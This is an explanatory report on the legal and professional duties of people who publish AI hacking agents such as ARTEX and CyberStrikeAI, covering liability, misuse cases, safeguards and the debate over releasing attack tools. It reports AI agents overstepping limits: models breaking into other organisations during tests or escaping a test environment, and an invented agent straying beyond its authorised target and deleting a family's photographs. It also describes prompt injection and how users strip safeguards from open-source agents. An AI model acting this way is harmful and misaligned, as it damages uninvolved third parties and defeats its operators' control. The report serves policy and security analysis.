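# Legal and professional duties of people who publish AI hacking tools

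## Who publishes hacking tools and how the law can reach them

An offensive tool is software for breaking into computer systems, whether in an authorised test or in an attack. Many do one small job. A scanner lists the machines on a network that run software with known weaknesses. An exploit is code that uses a particular weakness to make a system do something its owner did not allow, such as opening a private file to a stranger. Toolkits gather many exploits in a single menu. Security staff and criminals use much the same software, so people in the field call it dual-use, meaning it has both lawful and harmful uses.

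Many hacking tools are free to download. *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) describes open-source release as common practice in the security industry, though some companies that sell tools for undercover exercises vet their buyers first. A publisher is anyone who makes a tool available to others, free or for payment. When a stranger uses the tool to do harm, courts, regulators and the publisher's own colleagues may each have to decide how much responsibility, if any, the publisher bears. Language models have made this question harder because software can now choose many of the steps that a human attacker used to choose.

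### What separates a test from a crime

A penetration test is an attack on a system, made with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. Technically it can look identical to a break-in. Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008), in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe testers launching real attacks on real systems and concede that systems may break however experienced the tester is. Permission makes this lawful, so managers approve the test in writing and agree the rules before testing starts. Testers who receive a list of addresses should check that the client controls them. In its pages on wireless networks, the handbook also warns against probing the devices of neighbours within range.

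European criminal law also distinguishes authorised from unauthorised access. The European Union's *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) obliges member states to punish people who intentionally get past a security measure and enter a system "without right", meaning without authorisation from the owner or another right holder, or in a way that national law does not permit. According to the directive's preamble, a person commits no crime if a company assigned them to test its security or if they did not know that the access was unauthorised.

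The permission has to come from the right person, and a signed contract with one arm of government may not stop another from treating the work as a crime. In 2019 Iowa's state courts hired two testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, to test their security, including the physical security of their buildings. De Mercurio and Wynn (2026), in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County*, say the job covered five locations. The contract forbade them to force doors open or tamper with alarms, according to Krebs on Security's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020). One night they set off an alarm at the Dallas County courthouse and waited for the police, as the procedure required. According to their lawyer, Diaz (2026), in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, six officers confirmed the assignment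 and told the pair they were free to go, but the county sheriff then arrived and jailed them. Diaz, who is not neutral, blames a "turf war" between the sheriff and the state courts. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, and in January 2026 the county agreed to pay $600,000 to end the testers' lawsuit.

Permission can also be withdrawn. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), by the law firm Alston & Bird, summarises Amazon.com v. Perplexity AI, in which Amazon complained that Perplexity's AI browser kept entering customers' accounts after Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. The customers had willingly shared their passwords, but the judge thought Amazon was likely to win on some of its claims and granted a preliminary injunction, which is on hold during an appeal.

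### What an AI agent adds

An AI hacking agent is an offensive tool in which a language model plans and carries out an intrusion with little human direction. With a conventional tool, a person picks the target and the exploit and reads the result. The agent consists of the model and a surrounding program, usually called the scaffold. The user states a goal, the model proposes a step, and the scaffold runs it with ordinary hacking tools and returns the output. The model uses that output to choose the next step, and the process repeats until the agent reaches the goal or gives up.

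Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, argue that these agents loosen three limits at once. Nobody can list in advance what an agent will do, since the model may act differently on each run. Nobody can say how far the effects will spread, and a web page the agent reads may contain instructions that make it attack someone else. More people can also use the tool, because the agent supplies skill they lack. Older tools loosened one limit while the others held. An ordinary scanner could do severe damage inside a power plant, but few people could get it in there. Metasploit, a well-known toolkit, gave many people ready-made exploits, but its operator still had to choose the target.

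The argument is conceptual, and the claim of novelty rests on the writers' own knowledge of earlier tools. Its point about users has some support from the field. *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (The Hacker News, 2026) includes a warning from Italy's national incident-response team that such agents let loosely organised attackers reach a scale and effectiveness that used to depend on skilled operators.

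Two familiar precautions are much less effective when people publish AI hacking tools. One is coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a weakness to the maker and allowing time for a fix before publishing it. This works for a single exploit, but someone publishing a general agent has no particular maker to warn. The other is requiring a human to approve each dangerous step, which protects careful users from accidents but doesn't stop criminals, because they will approve the steps. In 2025, Happe and Cito held that greater autonomy called for safeguards like human approval and was no reason to withhold the tools. A year later, writing with Wachter, they thought the lack of reliable safeguards was reason enough to discuss proportionate restrictions on access.

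### The chain of people

Between the first line of code and the damage there are usually six parties.

The model developer trains the language model. A developer who keeps the model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it and cut them off, but one who releases it for download cannot, and users can remove its built-in refusals. The tool author writes the scaffold, often without meeting any users. The code host, typically GitHub, stores the project and lets anyone copy it. The seller of a hosted version runs the tool on its own machines for paying customers, so it can identify them, log what the agent does and switch it off. The user chooses a target and starts the agent. The victim usually has no contract with any of the others, which matters when the victim seeks compensation.

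The author and the seller of a hacking tool are most clearly its publishers, but one party can have more than one role. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their own models had broken into other organisations during tests. In those tests, each company was both the developer and the user of its models.

Happe and colleagues start with the user's responsibility, which they compare to an employer's responsibility for an agent. Someone who delegates a task stays responsible for what the delegate could foreseeably do. They contrast this with the philosopher Luciano Floridi's view that everyone who causally contributed to a harm bears full responsibility by default, whatever they intended. They test Floridi's view with a thought experiment in which a tool's author builds in the best safeguards available, and a user later swaps in a newer language model that gets past them. The tool itself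 has not changed, yet it can now do things its author could not reasonably have predicted. They think that blaming the author here would apply a duty retroactively to a time when nobody could have met it, although they allow that the author still helped to cause the harm.

In the thought experiment, nobody could have foreseen the new model's abilities. Few real authors could credibly claim this after several years of steadily improving models, so the thought experiment is probably more favorable to authors than real life is. They may not know which safeguard will fail, but they can expect that some will.

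### Intent, knowledge, carelessness

Legal responsibility often depends on a person's state of mind. A person acts with intent when they aim for the result, like someone who throws a brick to break a window. A person acts with knowledge when they are aware of the fact that makes the act wrong, whatever their aim, like a shopper who buys a bicycle after the seller admits stealing it. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, as when a driver glances at a phone and hits a parked car. Strict liability is liability for damage without proof that the defendant was careless. In English and American law, for example, the keeper of a tiger that escapes generally pays for the harm it causes, even if the lock was sound.

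In ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), Jack Nelson, security chief and deputy general counsel at the software company Ivanti, said that an owner who puts no lock on a tiger's cage is responsible for what the tiger does, and that this is a decent way to think about AI companies whose agents break loose. This is a negligence argument because a good lock would be a defence, which it would not be under strict liability.

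Knowledge is the hardest of the four to establish. Prosecutors who use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law in the United States, must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, as Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not look to the current Act for charges over agents that go astray by themselves. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagreed, saying that the first company to suffer such an incident could plead surprise but that nobody could after the second or third. Alston & Bird, whose view falls between these, expect intent to be difficult to prove when an agent does something nobody anticipated, unless the operator ignored earlier warnings or disabled safety controls. Courts can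 also count wilful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of an awkward fact, as knowledge.

All of these lawyers were considering companies that ran the agents themselves. Someone who publishes a tool for strangers is further removed, and knows only that somebody will probably misuse it, not who will or against whom. Whether that is enough for liability depends on the area of law.

### Five ways to hold a publisher to account

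- Criminal law: public prosecutors bring the case and must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the publisher committed a forbidden act with the state of mind the offence requires, which under the EU directive's rule on hacking tools means a direct intent that people use them for crime.
- Export licensing: a government department enforces it and must show that the publisher sent a controlled item abroad without a required licence. Controlled items include software specially designed to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself, which is the term in export law for software that evades or defeats a device's protections to extract or alter data or change how a program runs.
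- Civil claims: the injured person sues and must usually show that the publisher caused the loss and broke a legal obligation, such as a duty of care, which is an obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming a particular class of people.
- Platform rules: the code host enforces its own terms of use and need only conclude that a project breaks them.
- Professional norms: colleagues, employers, conferences and certifying bodies enforce these, and the critic only has to persuade them that the publisher fell short of accepted practice.

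A publisher who avoids criminal charges can still be sued. Criminal enforcement depends heavily on what prosecutors and police choose to pursue. ABC News reported that FBI director Kash Patel told Congress in September 2026 that the bureau should go after people who create AI models in order to commit crimes, and should not punish those who lawfully made something that a criminal then altered. Civil suits do not depend on the FBI's priorities. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI already faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and that Anthropic calls liability for autonomous AI an open legal question. Alston & Bird note a recent California law under which a company that developed, modified or used an AI system generally cannot escape civil liability just by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

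Export rules can apply to a publisher who has harmed nobody, because the violation is the unlicensed transfer itself. Professional norms have the least formal force, but they can work before release, before anyone is harmed. It is unclear how well they work. Of the 15 research prototypes that Happe and Cito reviewed, 13 came with some discussion of ethics, but only one paper mentioned an ethics board. Ten released their code or other materials.

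### A volunteer, a company and two accidents of publication

An invented case makes the five easier to compare. A volunteer writes an AI hacking agent and puts it on GitHub, free for anyone to copy, with a notice that people should use it only on systems they own or have permission to test. A company runs the code on its own servers and sells access to businesses that want to test their own systems. The volunteer gets no money from these sales. Both versions rely on a language model that another firm trained.

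A criminal the volunteer has never heard of downloads the free version and uses it to attack a dental clinic. The criminal copies the patients' records, and the clinic cannot open for a week.

Separately, a small accountancy office pays for the hosted version and signs a form authorising a test of its own network. During the test, the agent goes outside the permitted target, reaches a storage drive belonging to the family next door and deletes the only copy of their photographs. Neither the accountants nor anyone at the company told the agent to go there.

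The clinic can at least say what kind of person meant to harm it, though the police may never find that person, but in the family's case nobody meant any harm.

A real example closely resembles the volunteer's half of the case. CyberStrikeAI was a free AI hacking agent with much the same notice on its front page. The Chinese security company ThreatBook bought it in September 2026 and withdrew the free version two months later because attackers were using it. Other people's copies stayed online. ThreatBook's *News Releases* (2026) present a "Pro" version as the replacement.

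## Open-source AI hacking agents and what has been done with them

CyberStrikeAI was one of many. *The Rise of AI Pentesting Agents* (Cankurt, 2026) counts at least 39 open-source agents of this kind. Some come from funded companies and others from people known only by a username. They carry much the same warnings, but they differ in what they need before they can start, how much they do on their own, and whether anyone has traced a real break-in to them.

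### The agents and their publishers

Keygraph's *Shannon* is the free edition of a commercial product. According to its documentation, the user supplies a web application's address and a copy of its source code, then starts Shannon with a single command. Some agents search the code for likely weaknesses, others attack the running application to test them, and the final report lists only the attacks that worked. A run takes 1 to 1.5 hours and costs about $50 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a model from 2025. Keygraph recommends Anthropic's models and treats other companies' models as experimental. It tells users to get the owner's written permission and never to run Shannon on a production system, because the agent may change or delete data.

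Shannon's licence, AGPL-3.0, requires anyone who offers a modified version as an online service to publish their changes. It doesn't restrict whom users may attack, and the rule about written permission is a notice separate from the licence. Shannon's need for source code probably limits misuse more, whether or not Keygraph intended it to. A business testing its own application has the code, but an outside attacker usually doesn't unless the target runs open-source software.

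Strix can test an application from outside with only its address. It came out in August 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to the University of Nebraska Omaha's *Strix review*. It works with OpenAI's models and many others, including models that run on the user's own computer, and it has an unattended mode for servers that check every change to a program. A two-sentence warning at the foot of the Strix page tells users to test only applications they own or have permission to test, and that they are responsible for using Strix ethically and legally.

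A developer who uses the name elder-plinius released T3MP3ST in July 2026 under AGPL-3.0. It has no model of its own and needs no new account, because it controls a coding assistant the user has already installed, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. SourcePulse's *T3MP3ST by elder-plinius* lists 35 built-in tools and a setting that raises the number to 83. By default, its network tools can reach only the target the user has named.

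PentestGPT began as an academic project that Gelei Deng and colleagues published in 2024. The current version also runs on third-party assistants, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In its default mode, it studies the target, breaks in and writes up the steps, and Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* (2026) describes this process as having no human in the loop.

CAI (Cybersecurity AI) comes from the Spanish company Alias Robotics. Its developers have put more work than most into keeping the agent itself under control, including building and testing a defence against prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in what an agent reads. HexStrike AI, from 2025, is much simpler. It connects a language model assistant to a large collection of ordinary hacking tools and leaves the reasoning to the assistant.

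ARTEX is now the best-known agent. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it on GitHub in July 2026, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), although Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, gives August. ARTEX divides the work of an intrusion among several specialised agents and works with Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Grok and other models. Autumn-27 said it was for authorised tests within a defined scope.

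### How capable they are

In 2024, agents did badly against real weaknesses that nobody had described to them. Zhu (2024), in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, put a planning agent in charge of several specialist agents. On 14 real weaknesses, this team of agents did up to 4.3 times better than earlier designs. Scores from that period depended heavily on how much help the agent got. Cankurt compares GPT-4, which exploited 87% of a set of known weaknesses when it had their published descriptions, with agents that solved 13% of the real weaknesses in a benchmark called CVE-Bench.

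By 2026, the published scores on practice targets were close to perfect. Keygraph reports that Shannon solved 100 of 104 challenges in a modified version of a benchmark from XBOW, a company that makes a commercial hacking agent. Keygraph scored the results itself, and it had removed the hints but supplied the source code, which makes the test easier than what an outside attacker faces. T3MP3ST's developer reports that the agent found all ten weaknesses in a test set that became public after the model's training had ended, so the model can't have memorised them. The developer calls the result only directional because the sample is small. Patterson (2026), in *Open-source AI Pentesting Tools are Getting Uncomfortably Good*, ran CAI, Shannon and a third tool in a lab and found that they worked more like a human tester than a scanner.

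All of these tests used weaknesses that were planted or already known. In July 2026 the security company ZeroPath set a much harder task, described in *Introducing CatastropheBench* (2026). Agents running on the best available models had to find an unknown weakness in some of the internet's most important software and build an exploit that would let an attacker run code remotely. All of them scored zero. Stronger models have come out since, so that result may already be out of date.

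Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike said in ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) that AI hacking agents have not come up with new types of weakness, but do what humans would do, faster and against more targets. The FBI's notice describes ARTEX as especially good at getting in through neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services that nobody has switched off. Some ARTEX users went from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours. Sabin's *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (2026) includes CrowdStrike's account of one group that used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days.

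These field reports are not controlled measurements, because investigators see only the attacks that someone noticed and rarely know how many runs failed undetected. But unlike the benchmarks, the reports cover real networks with real defenders.

### From forum talk to stolen data

News coverage tends not to distinguish between three kinds of evidence about misuse. The weakest is discussion of using a tool for attacks. In 2025 the security company Check Point saw people on criminal forums discussing how to use HexStrike AI against newly announced flaws in Citrix network equipment. Such discussion shows interest, but the people involved may never have got the tool to work.

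A better clue about HexStrike AI came from a server that hackers had left exposed, which held a copy of the tool in December 2025. A later look at the same server turned up evidence of a hacking campaign. During the intrusions, the hackers had used DeepSeek to write attack plans and Claude to assess weaknesses, so the copy doesn't prove that they used HexStrike AI in the campaign.

There was even less evidence of misuse of T3MP3ST when it came out. The OECD's *AI Tool T3MP3ST Automates Hacking with Claude Code* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards, recorded no actual harm as of July 2026. Resecurity's *When AI Becomes the Attacker* names T3MP3ST, Strix and PentestGPT among the agents that make hacking easier, but this general warning isn't evidence that criminals have used each one. None of the intrusions described below involved these three, Shannon or CAI.

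Some published figures cover attempted attacks, which may not have succeeded. In its first notice on ARTEX, dated 13 November 2026, the FBI said that an attack on customers of a backup service from the software company ConnectWise had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 further customer accounts. Six days later, Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) carried a version of the notice in which the attack had led to "attempted sign-ins" to those accounts. CrowdStrike's figure of 200 organisations also counts targets, which the group may or may not have entered. Sabin also cites a count by the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that Chinese-speaking hackers used Cairn, another free agent, in 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September.

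Three tools have reached the highest level, a confirmed intrusion that investigators traced to a named agent.

ARTEX has the longest record. The FBI links it to attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. South Korea's government called it "highly likely" that attackers had used ARTEX in breaches at more than seven institutions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese AI Tool Pulled to Prevent 'Misuse' after South Korea Hacks* (2026). The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike thought the suspect was most likely a 26-year-old in China who had used both ARTEX and Claude Code.

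Sabin reports that Google found hackers had used Cairn during an intrusion into the American aerospace sector. Kaspersky researchers found CyberStrikeAI in attacks on education organisations in Africa and Latin America. The Hacker News reports that the attackers used the agent after they had got in, and that it helped them take over whole networks. CyberStrikeAI therefore made those break-ins much worse, but the attackers may have first got in without it.

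Investigators can identify ARTEX partly because it may leave the word "artex" in file names and in the label its traffic shows to the systems it contacts. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" for ordinary language models, warns that attackers may change or fake such labels. Careful users of any agent are therefore probably missing from the record, and a tool that leaves no signature will appear to be misused less than it is.

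In late February 2026, an autonomous bot using an account called hackerbot-claw attacked open-source projects on GitHub. It looked for projects whose automated build scripts would run code submitted by strangers, and in some cases it used those scripts to steal the projects' access keys. Trivy, a widely used security scanner, suffered the most damage and lost its published releases. The account's profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on a Claude model. Because anyone can write anything in a profile, the evidence for the attacks is much stronger than the evidence for which software carried them out, or for whether any publisher other than the bot's operator was involved.

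### What publishers do to limit harm

Anyone can edit open-source code, so a safeguard inside the code lasts only as long as the user wants it.

| Measure | Example | After someone edits the code |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to get permission | Strix, Shannon, CyberStrikeAI | No effect on what the agent does, before or after |
| Human approval of steps | CyberStrikeAI offered human oversight; PentestGPT's default mode has none | Gone |
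| Limit to a named target | T3MP3ST, by default | Gone |
| Logs | Shannon, on the user's computer | The user can delete them |
| Identity check | Accounts with a hosted service or a model developer | Still there, on somebody else's server |
| Features reserved for customers | Shannon's paid edition | Still there, unless the private code leaks |
| Withdrawal | ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI | Copies carry on |

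The first four mostly protect people from honest users' mistakes. In the invented case, a limit like T3MP3ST's could have saved the family's photographs by keeping the hosted agent from reaching the storage drive next door. It would not have protected the clinic, because the criminal would have entered the clinic as the target. A block on the network tools holds even when the model misunderstands, whereas the exclusions a user can put in Strix's instruction file work only if the model reads and follows them.

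Shannon saves a log of what each agent did and the instructions it received. This helps an honest tester explain an accident to a client, but a criminal's logs are stored on the criminal's own computer, where others can't easily see them.

Editing an agent doesn't remove the model developer's control over the user's account. Someone who runs Shannon on Claude needs access through Anthropic or a cloud company, and either can close the account. AI laboratories also limit what their own models will do. But the user can often choose a different model. The FBI's November notice cites an analysis of copies of ARTEX under attackers' control. They mostly ran on Chinese models, chiefly DeepSeek's Flash family, which is cheap and capable and showed no visible guardrails when the user presented the job as a penetration test. Strix can use a model on the user's own machine, which leaves no account to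 close. Greig reports that Amazon also found hackers using ARTEX to steal other people's access to AI models and then using it for further theft, in which case an identity check would lead to a victim.

Publishers could also delay releasing a tool until they know more about how people will use it. ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI were instead published first and withdrawn after the damage. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, quotes the statement in which Autumn-27 called malicious use "entirely counter to my original intent" and moved the project to closed source. Autumn-27 also denied responsibility for anyone's illegal conduct.

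ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal on 8 October. The withdrawal didn't prevent this rise, but it may not have caused it either, since the bank attacks had made ARTEX famous and some of the panels belong to researchers and authorised testers. The FBI says the tool still circulates through copies, translations and a commercial version called ARTEX PRO. CyberStrikeAI had more than 1,300 copies on GitHub when ThreatBook took it down.

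Some of the copies have their own publishers. Cox (2026), in *I'm not going to remove the repository*, spoke to several people who were still distributing ARTEX on GitHub in November, and the title quotes one of them. Their position differs from Autumn-27's in July, even if the code is identical, because anyone who posted it after the bank attacks became public could easily have known what others had done with it. Where responsibility depends on knowledge, the tool's maker could have a better defence than someone who only copied it.

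Users can't get around a restriction by editing the code if the restricted features are only in a paid edition, because they don't have the code for those features. Shannon's paid edition analyzes source code more deeply than the free one and tests an application's business rules, which the free one does not. Keygraph appears to have commercial reasons for this, but it also means that its strongest features go to customers it can identify. The volunteer in the invented case has no customers, so withholding features would defeat the purpose of the project.

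### What the agent adds to the model

How far an agent's author helped to cause a break-in depends partly on what the attacker could have done with the language model alone. Meyers compares the model to a car's engine and the agent, which he calls a harness, to the body, frame and wheels. By this analogy, the author's contribution is large, because an engine can't take anyone anywhere without the rest of the car.

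The software developer Thomas Ptacek goes further. In a comment that Willison (2026) quoted in July, when people were discussing how OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment, Ptacek said he thought an open-weight model from 2025 with a harness built for penetration testing could do the same kind of thing and break into most networks. If he is right, the model needn't be special and much of the danger comes from the harness. His opinion is informed, but nobody has tested it.

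Other facts make the author's share look smaller. PentestGPT and T3MP3ST now run on top of general coding assistants, which can already plan, run programs and correct their own mistakes. The author adds instructions and a collection of tools, many of which other people wrote. The suspect in the South Korean case had Claude Code as well as ARTEX, and the published accounts don't show which did more.

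The clearest test of how much the agent contributes would keep the model fixed, change only the agent, and compare results on the same targets. Zhu's 2024 experiment came close, and its better arrangement of agents performed up to 4.3 times as well as earlier ones. That advantage may have shrunk, since it came partly from the planning agent's long-range planning, which newer models do much better on their own. Sam Rubin of Palo Alto Networks gives weight to both the model and the agent, telling Sabin that open-weight models are getting close to the best closed ones and, combined with tools like ARTEX and Cairn, are "really hitting organizations hard".

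An average across benchmarks doesn't show how much the tool helped a particular attacker. Meyers points out that a few years ago many people had the intent to hack but not the skill, and that now the intent is enough. Such a person may be able to attack a clinic only because of the agent. A skilled state group could have broken into any one of its targets without help, but the agent lets it attack more of them. Some of its victims would therefore not have been attacked without the tool, though it is almost impossible to say which ones.

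Authors can also reply that the attacker would have downloaded something else. This is often true, since dozens of free agents are available. But every author can say it, and if it excuses each of them, then none of them contributed to a problem they plainly created together. The reply is stronger for the latest of many similar tools than for an early one.

According to ThreatRoundup, people still choose the targets and supervise the runs in the campaigns that the FBI describes, so a deliberate human decision comes between the publisher and the victim. The same was true at the clinic. Nobody chose the family next door as a target, and the closest thing to a cause in that case is how someone built or configured the agent.

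## The security profession's dispute over publishing attack tools

Security researchers were arguing about what a tool's author owes to strangers long before any tool could choose its own next step. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who leads attack simulation at the company, describes the culture behind the argument. Early hackers traded magazines, posted to mailing lists, and expected one another to share what they learned. Metasploit, which H. D. Moore released in 2003 and the security company Rapid7 bought in 2009, gave people a common way to build and launch exploits. A free operating system now called Kali came with a toolkit already installed.

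Some of this openness grew out of frustration with software makers, who in the early 2000s often delayed the publication of flaws in their products or threatened to sue the people who found them. Some researchers responded by publishing flaws without telling the maker first, a practice called full disclosure. Coordinated disclosure, in which the maker is told first, is now much more common, but Happe and Cito note that many researchers attach strict deadlines to it because makers could otherwise stall. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives a maker 90 days to produce a fix and users 30 more to install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days.

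These deadlines apply to flaws, but the security profession never agreed on anything similar for attack tools. In 2019, its members argued over whether to release such tools for free at all.

### The quarrel of 2019

Andrew Thompson, who worked for the incident-response company Mandiant, then part of FireEye, started the dispute with a blog post. *Adding to the Dialogue*, by daniel-infosec, explains that Thompson argued that unrestricted release of offensive tools does more harm than good, and cited the company's evidence from real break-ins. Thompson objected only to putting the tools on the public internet, not to attack simulation itself.

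In *Security community tools help intruders*, Richard Bejtlich, a former chief security officer of Mandiant, argues mainly that published tools reduce the cost of intrusions, which defenders have spent years trying to raise. Intruders used to bear the expense of writing their own tools, but now penetration testers write tools for them. Elite groups are few and attack few targets, but any extortionist can use a published tool, so organisations that no spy agency would bother with are attacked with tools similar in quality to those of elite groups. Shared tools also make it harder to work out who is responsible for a break-in, because anyone could have downloaded them.

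*Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019), a blog post by a volunteer who played the attacker in a student security competition, replied to Thompson. It argues that free tools let people check their own systems, and that closing off access would hurt the weakest organisations most. It adds that using popular tools puts attackers at a disadvantage, because defenders know what to look for. Amit Serper, another researcher, made the related point that skilled groups who couldn't use a public tool would write something defenders had never seen. Miessler quotes him in *Comparing Offensive Security Tooling and Gun Control*.

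Other defenders of release care more about who controls the information. Privacy International's *In Defense of Offensive Hacking Tools* treats hacking as a check on companies that call their products secure, because the public otherwise has only the companies' word. Tenable's *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* argues that removing exploit code leaves defenders without it while criminals keep sharing it in underground forums. The blogger scriptjunkie listed arguments on both sides, including that shared code lets people without money or connections learn the trade and show what they can do.

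Both camps cite Mimikatz, a program that extracts passwords from Windows. According to the 2019 reply, its author published the code after someone stole the program at a conference in Russia, and many security products can now counter it. Fussell says that state-backed hackers adopted it almost immediately. Both things happened, but they don't settle whether the defences outweigh the intrusions.

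Part of the dispute is about definitions. Thompson described a threat as a combination of motive, capability and opportunity, and counted a newly discovered flaw as an opportunity that becomes a capability when someone automates it. The reply objects that the opportunity is the insecure system itself, and that understanding a flaw is already a capability, if an immature one. If that is right, an article describing an attack and a program that performs it differ only in degree, and a rule against publishing tools has no natural boundary. But the difference was large in 2019, because turning an article into a working attack took skill and time.

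The more important disagreement is about who can learn from attack tools. Bejtlich accepts that clients learn from penetration tests, and the defenders of release accept that criminals use their tools. But Miessler cites a 2018 Gartner survey of 3,160 organisations with a chief information officer, in which 35% had no cybersecurity staff. Such organisations learn from a new tool on GitHub only when someone uses it against them. Miessler therefore favours release where the people exposed to a tool can learn from it, and is willing to discuss controls where they can't.

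In *Utilitarian Nightmare* (2020), security researcher Adam Caudill turns the dispute into questions that an author can ask before releasing a tool. Could an attacker of average skill carry out the attack without the tool? Does a patch exist, and have users had time to install it? Could users tell whether they were affected without the tool? Could publishing something else protect them without giving attackers everything? Caudill holds that good motives count for nothing if the result is bad, and is still unsure about one of the releases described in the essay. The questions are reasonable, but answering several of them requires numbers that an individual author doesn't have.

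### Does published exploit code help attackers?

Most of the research concerns exploits for single flaws. The CVE list, a public catalogue, gives each known flaw an identifier and a date, which researchers can match with records of patches and attacks. Toolkits have no such catalogue.

The most direct test is Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021), which covers almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020. Kenna Security, which sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first, paid for the study and supplied data on repairs at nearly 500 organisations. Fortinet, a firewall maker, contributed records of attacks. The study compares flaws whose exploit code came out before the patch with those whose code came out afterwards. Attacks ran an average of 98 days earlier when the code came first. An earlier volume had put the shift at 47 days.

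Cyentia concluded that publishing exploit code before a patch helps attackers. Early code did not lead defenders to patch sooner. Organisations took a mean of 63 days to fix a flaw when the code came first and 53 days when the patch did. Signatures, the patterns security products use to recognise an attack, also tended to arrive later when the code came first. This makes it less likely that better detection explains some of the apparent rise in attacks.

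Cyentia also claims to have ruled out all other explanations. That goes too far, because attacks can lead researchers to publish. When criminals are already using a flaw, researchers have good reason to study the attack and post working code before the patch is ready. Those flaws would have been attacked early even if no one had published code.

The study's larger numbers have a similar problem. Among flaws that attackers used, those with public code drew nearly 15 times as much attack activity, across six times as many organisations. But researchers and criminals probably both prefer popular products, and security products may recognise a public exploit more easily than a private one. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 1* has a better comparison because it looks at what happened around the code's release. Detected attacks rose five-fold once the code was public. New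 signatures could explain some of that rise, but probably not all of it.

The same data also supports the other side. By Cyentia's percentages, attackers used about one in five of the flaws that had public code and about one in 40 of those that didn't. However, about two thirds of the flaws they used had no public code.

Published exploits ought to help defenders detect attacks, and *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (Shoaib, Suh and colleagues, 2026) measured how long this takes. It examined 45 flaws, mostly in web applications, of which 37 eventually got a published detection rule. In 33 of those 37 cases, a public exploit came first, by a median of 22 days. An attacker who finds the exploit on GitHub therefore typically has about three weeks before defenders have a ready-made rule.

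But they also found a use for the code during that gap. They built a program that writes detection rules from a public exploit without running the exploit. Its rules detected attacks on 43 of the 45 flaws, including all ten for which the security company Splunk had no rule. Most of these rules show only that someone contacted the vulnerable part of a system, but for 12 flaws they gave evidence of the exploit itself. Analysts now write most detection rules by hand. If defenders adopted something like this program, the publishers' argument that code helps detection would become much stronger.

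### Attacks that come before publication

Several companies now report that attackers move faster than they used to. In Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), Mandiant estimates that the mean time to exploitation in 2025 was minus seven days, so attacks began, on average, a week before a patch existed. The mean was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In *State of Exploitation 2026*, Garrity (2026) found that, of 884 flaws first seen exploited in 2025, about 29% were attacked on or before the day they were published, up from 23.6% in 2024. In the first half of 2026 the share fell to 23.4% of 495 flaws, according to Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026), but the median time from publication to known exploitation shortened from 120 days to 80.

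A mean of minus seven days and a median of 80 can both be right, because the two companies track different flaws and measure from different starting points. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, explain how fragile such averages are. They cite earlier work on 3,164 flaws with public exploit code, in which the median time to the code's publication was two days and the mean was 91. In their own data on 3,758 exploited flaws, most of the "exploitation dates" were actually the day a catalogue listed the flaw, sometimes years after the attacks began. They also found that one data feed had recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack, an error that produced 40% of the exploitation dates in their first measurement. Anyone who used such data to study whether publication leads to attacks would have found that it did so immediately, because of this error.

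Despite these problems, the figures support part of the case for release. Many first attacks now happen before anyone publishes exploit code, so published code can't have caused them. VulnCheck (2026), where Patrick Garrity works, reports that 56.4% of the new flaws that ransomware gangs used in 2025 were discovered because someone was already exploiting them. A third still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, which shows that capable gangs have their own sources.

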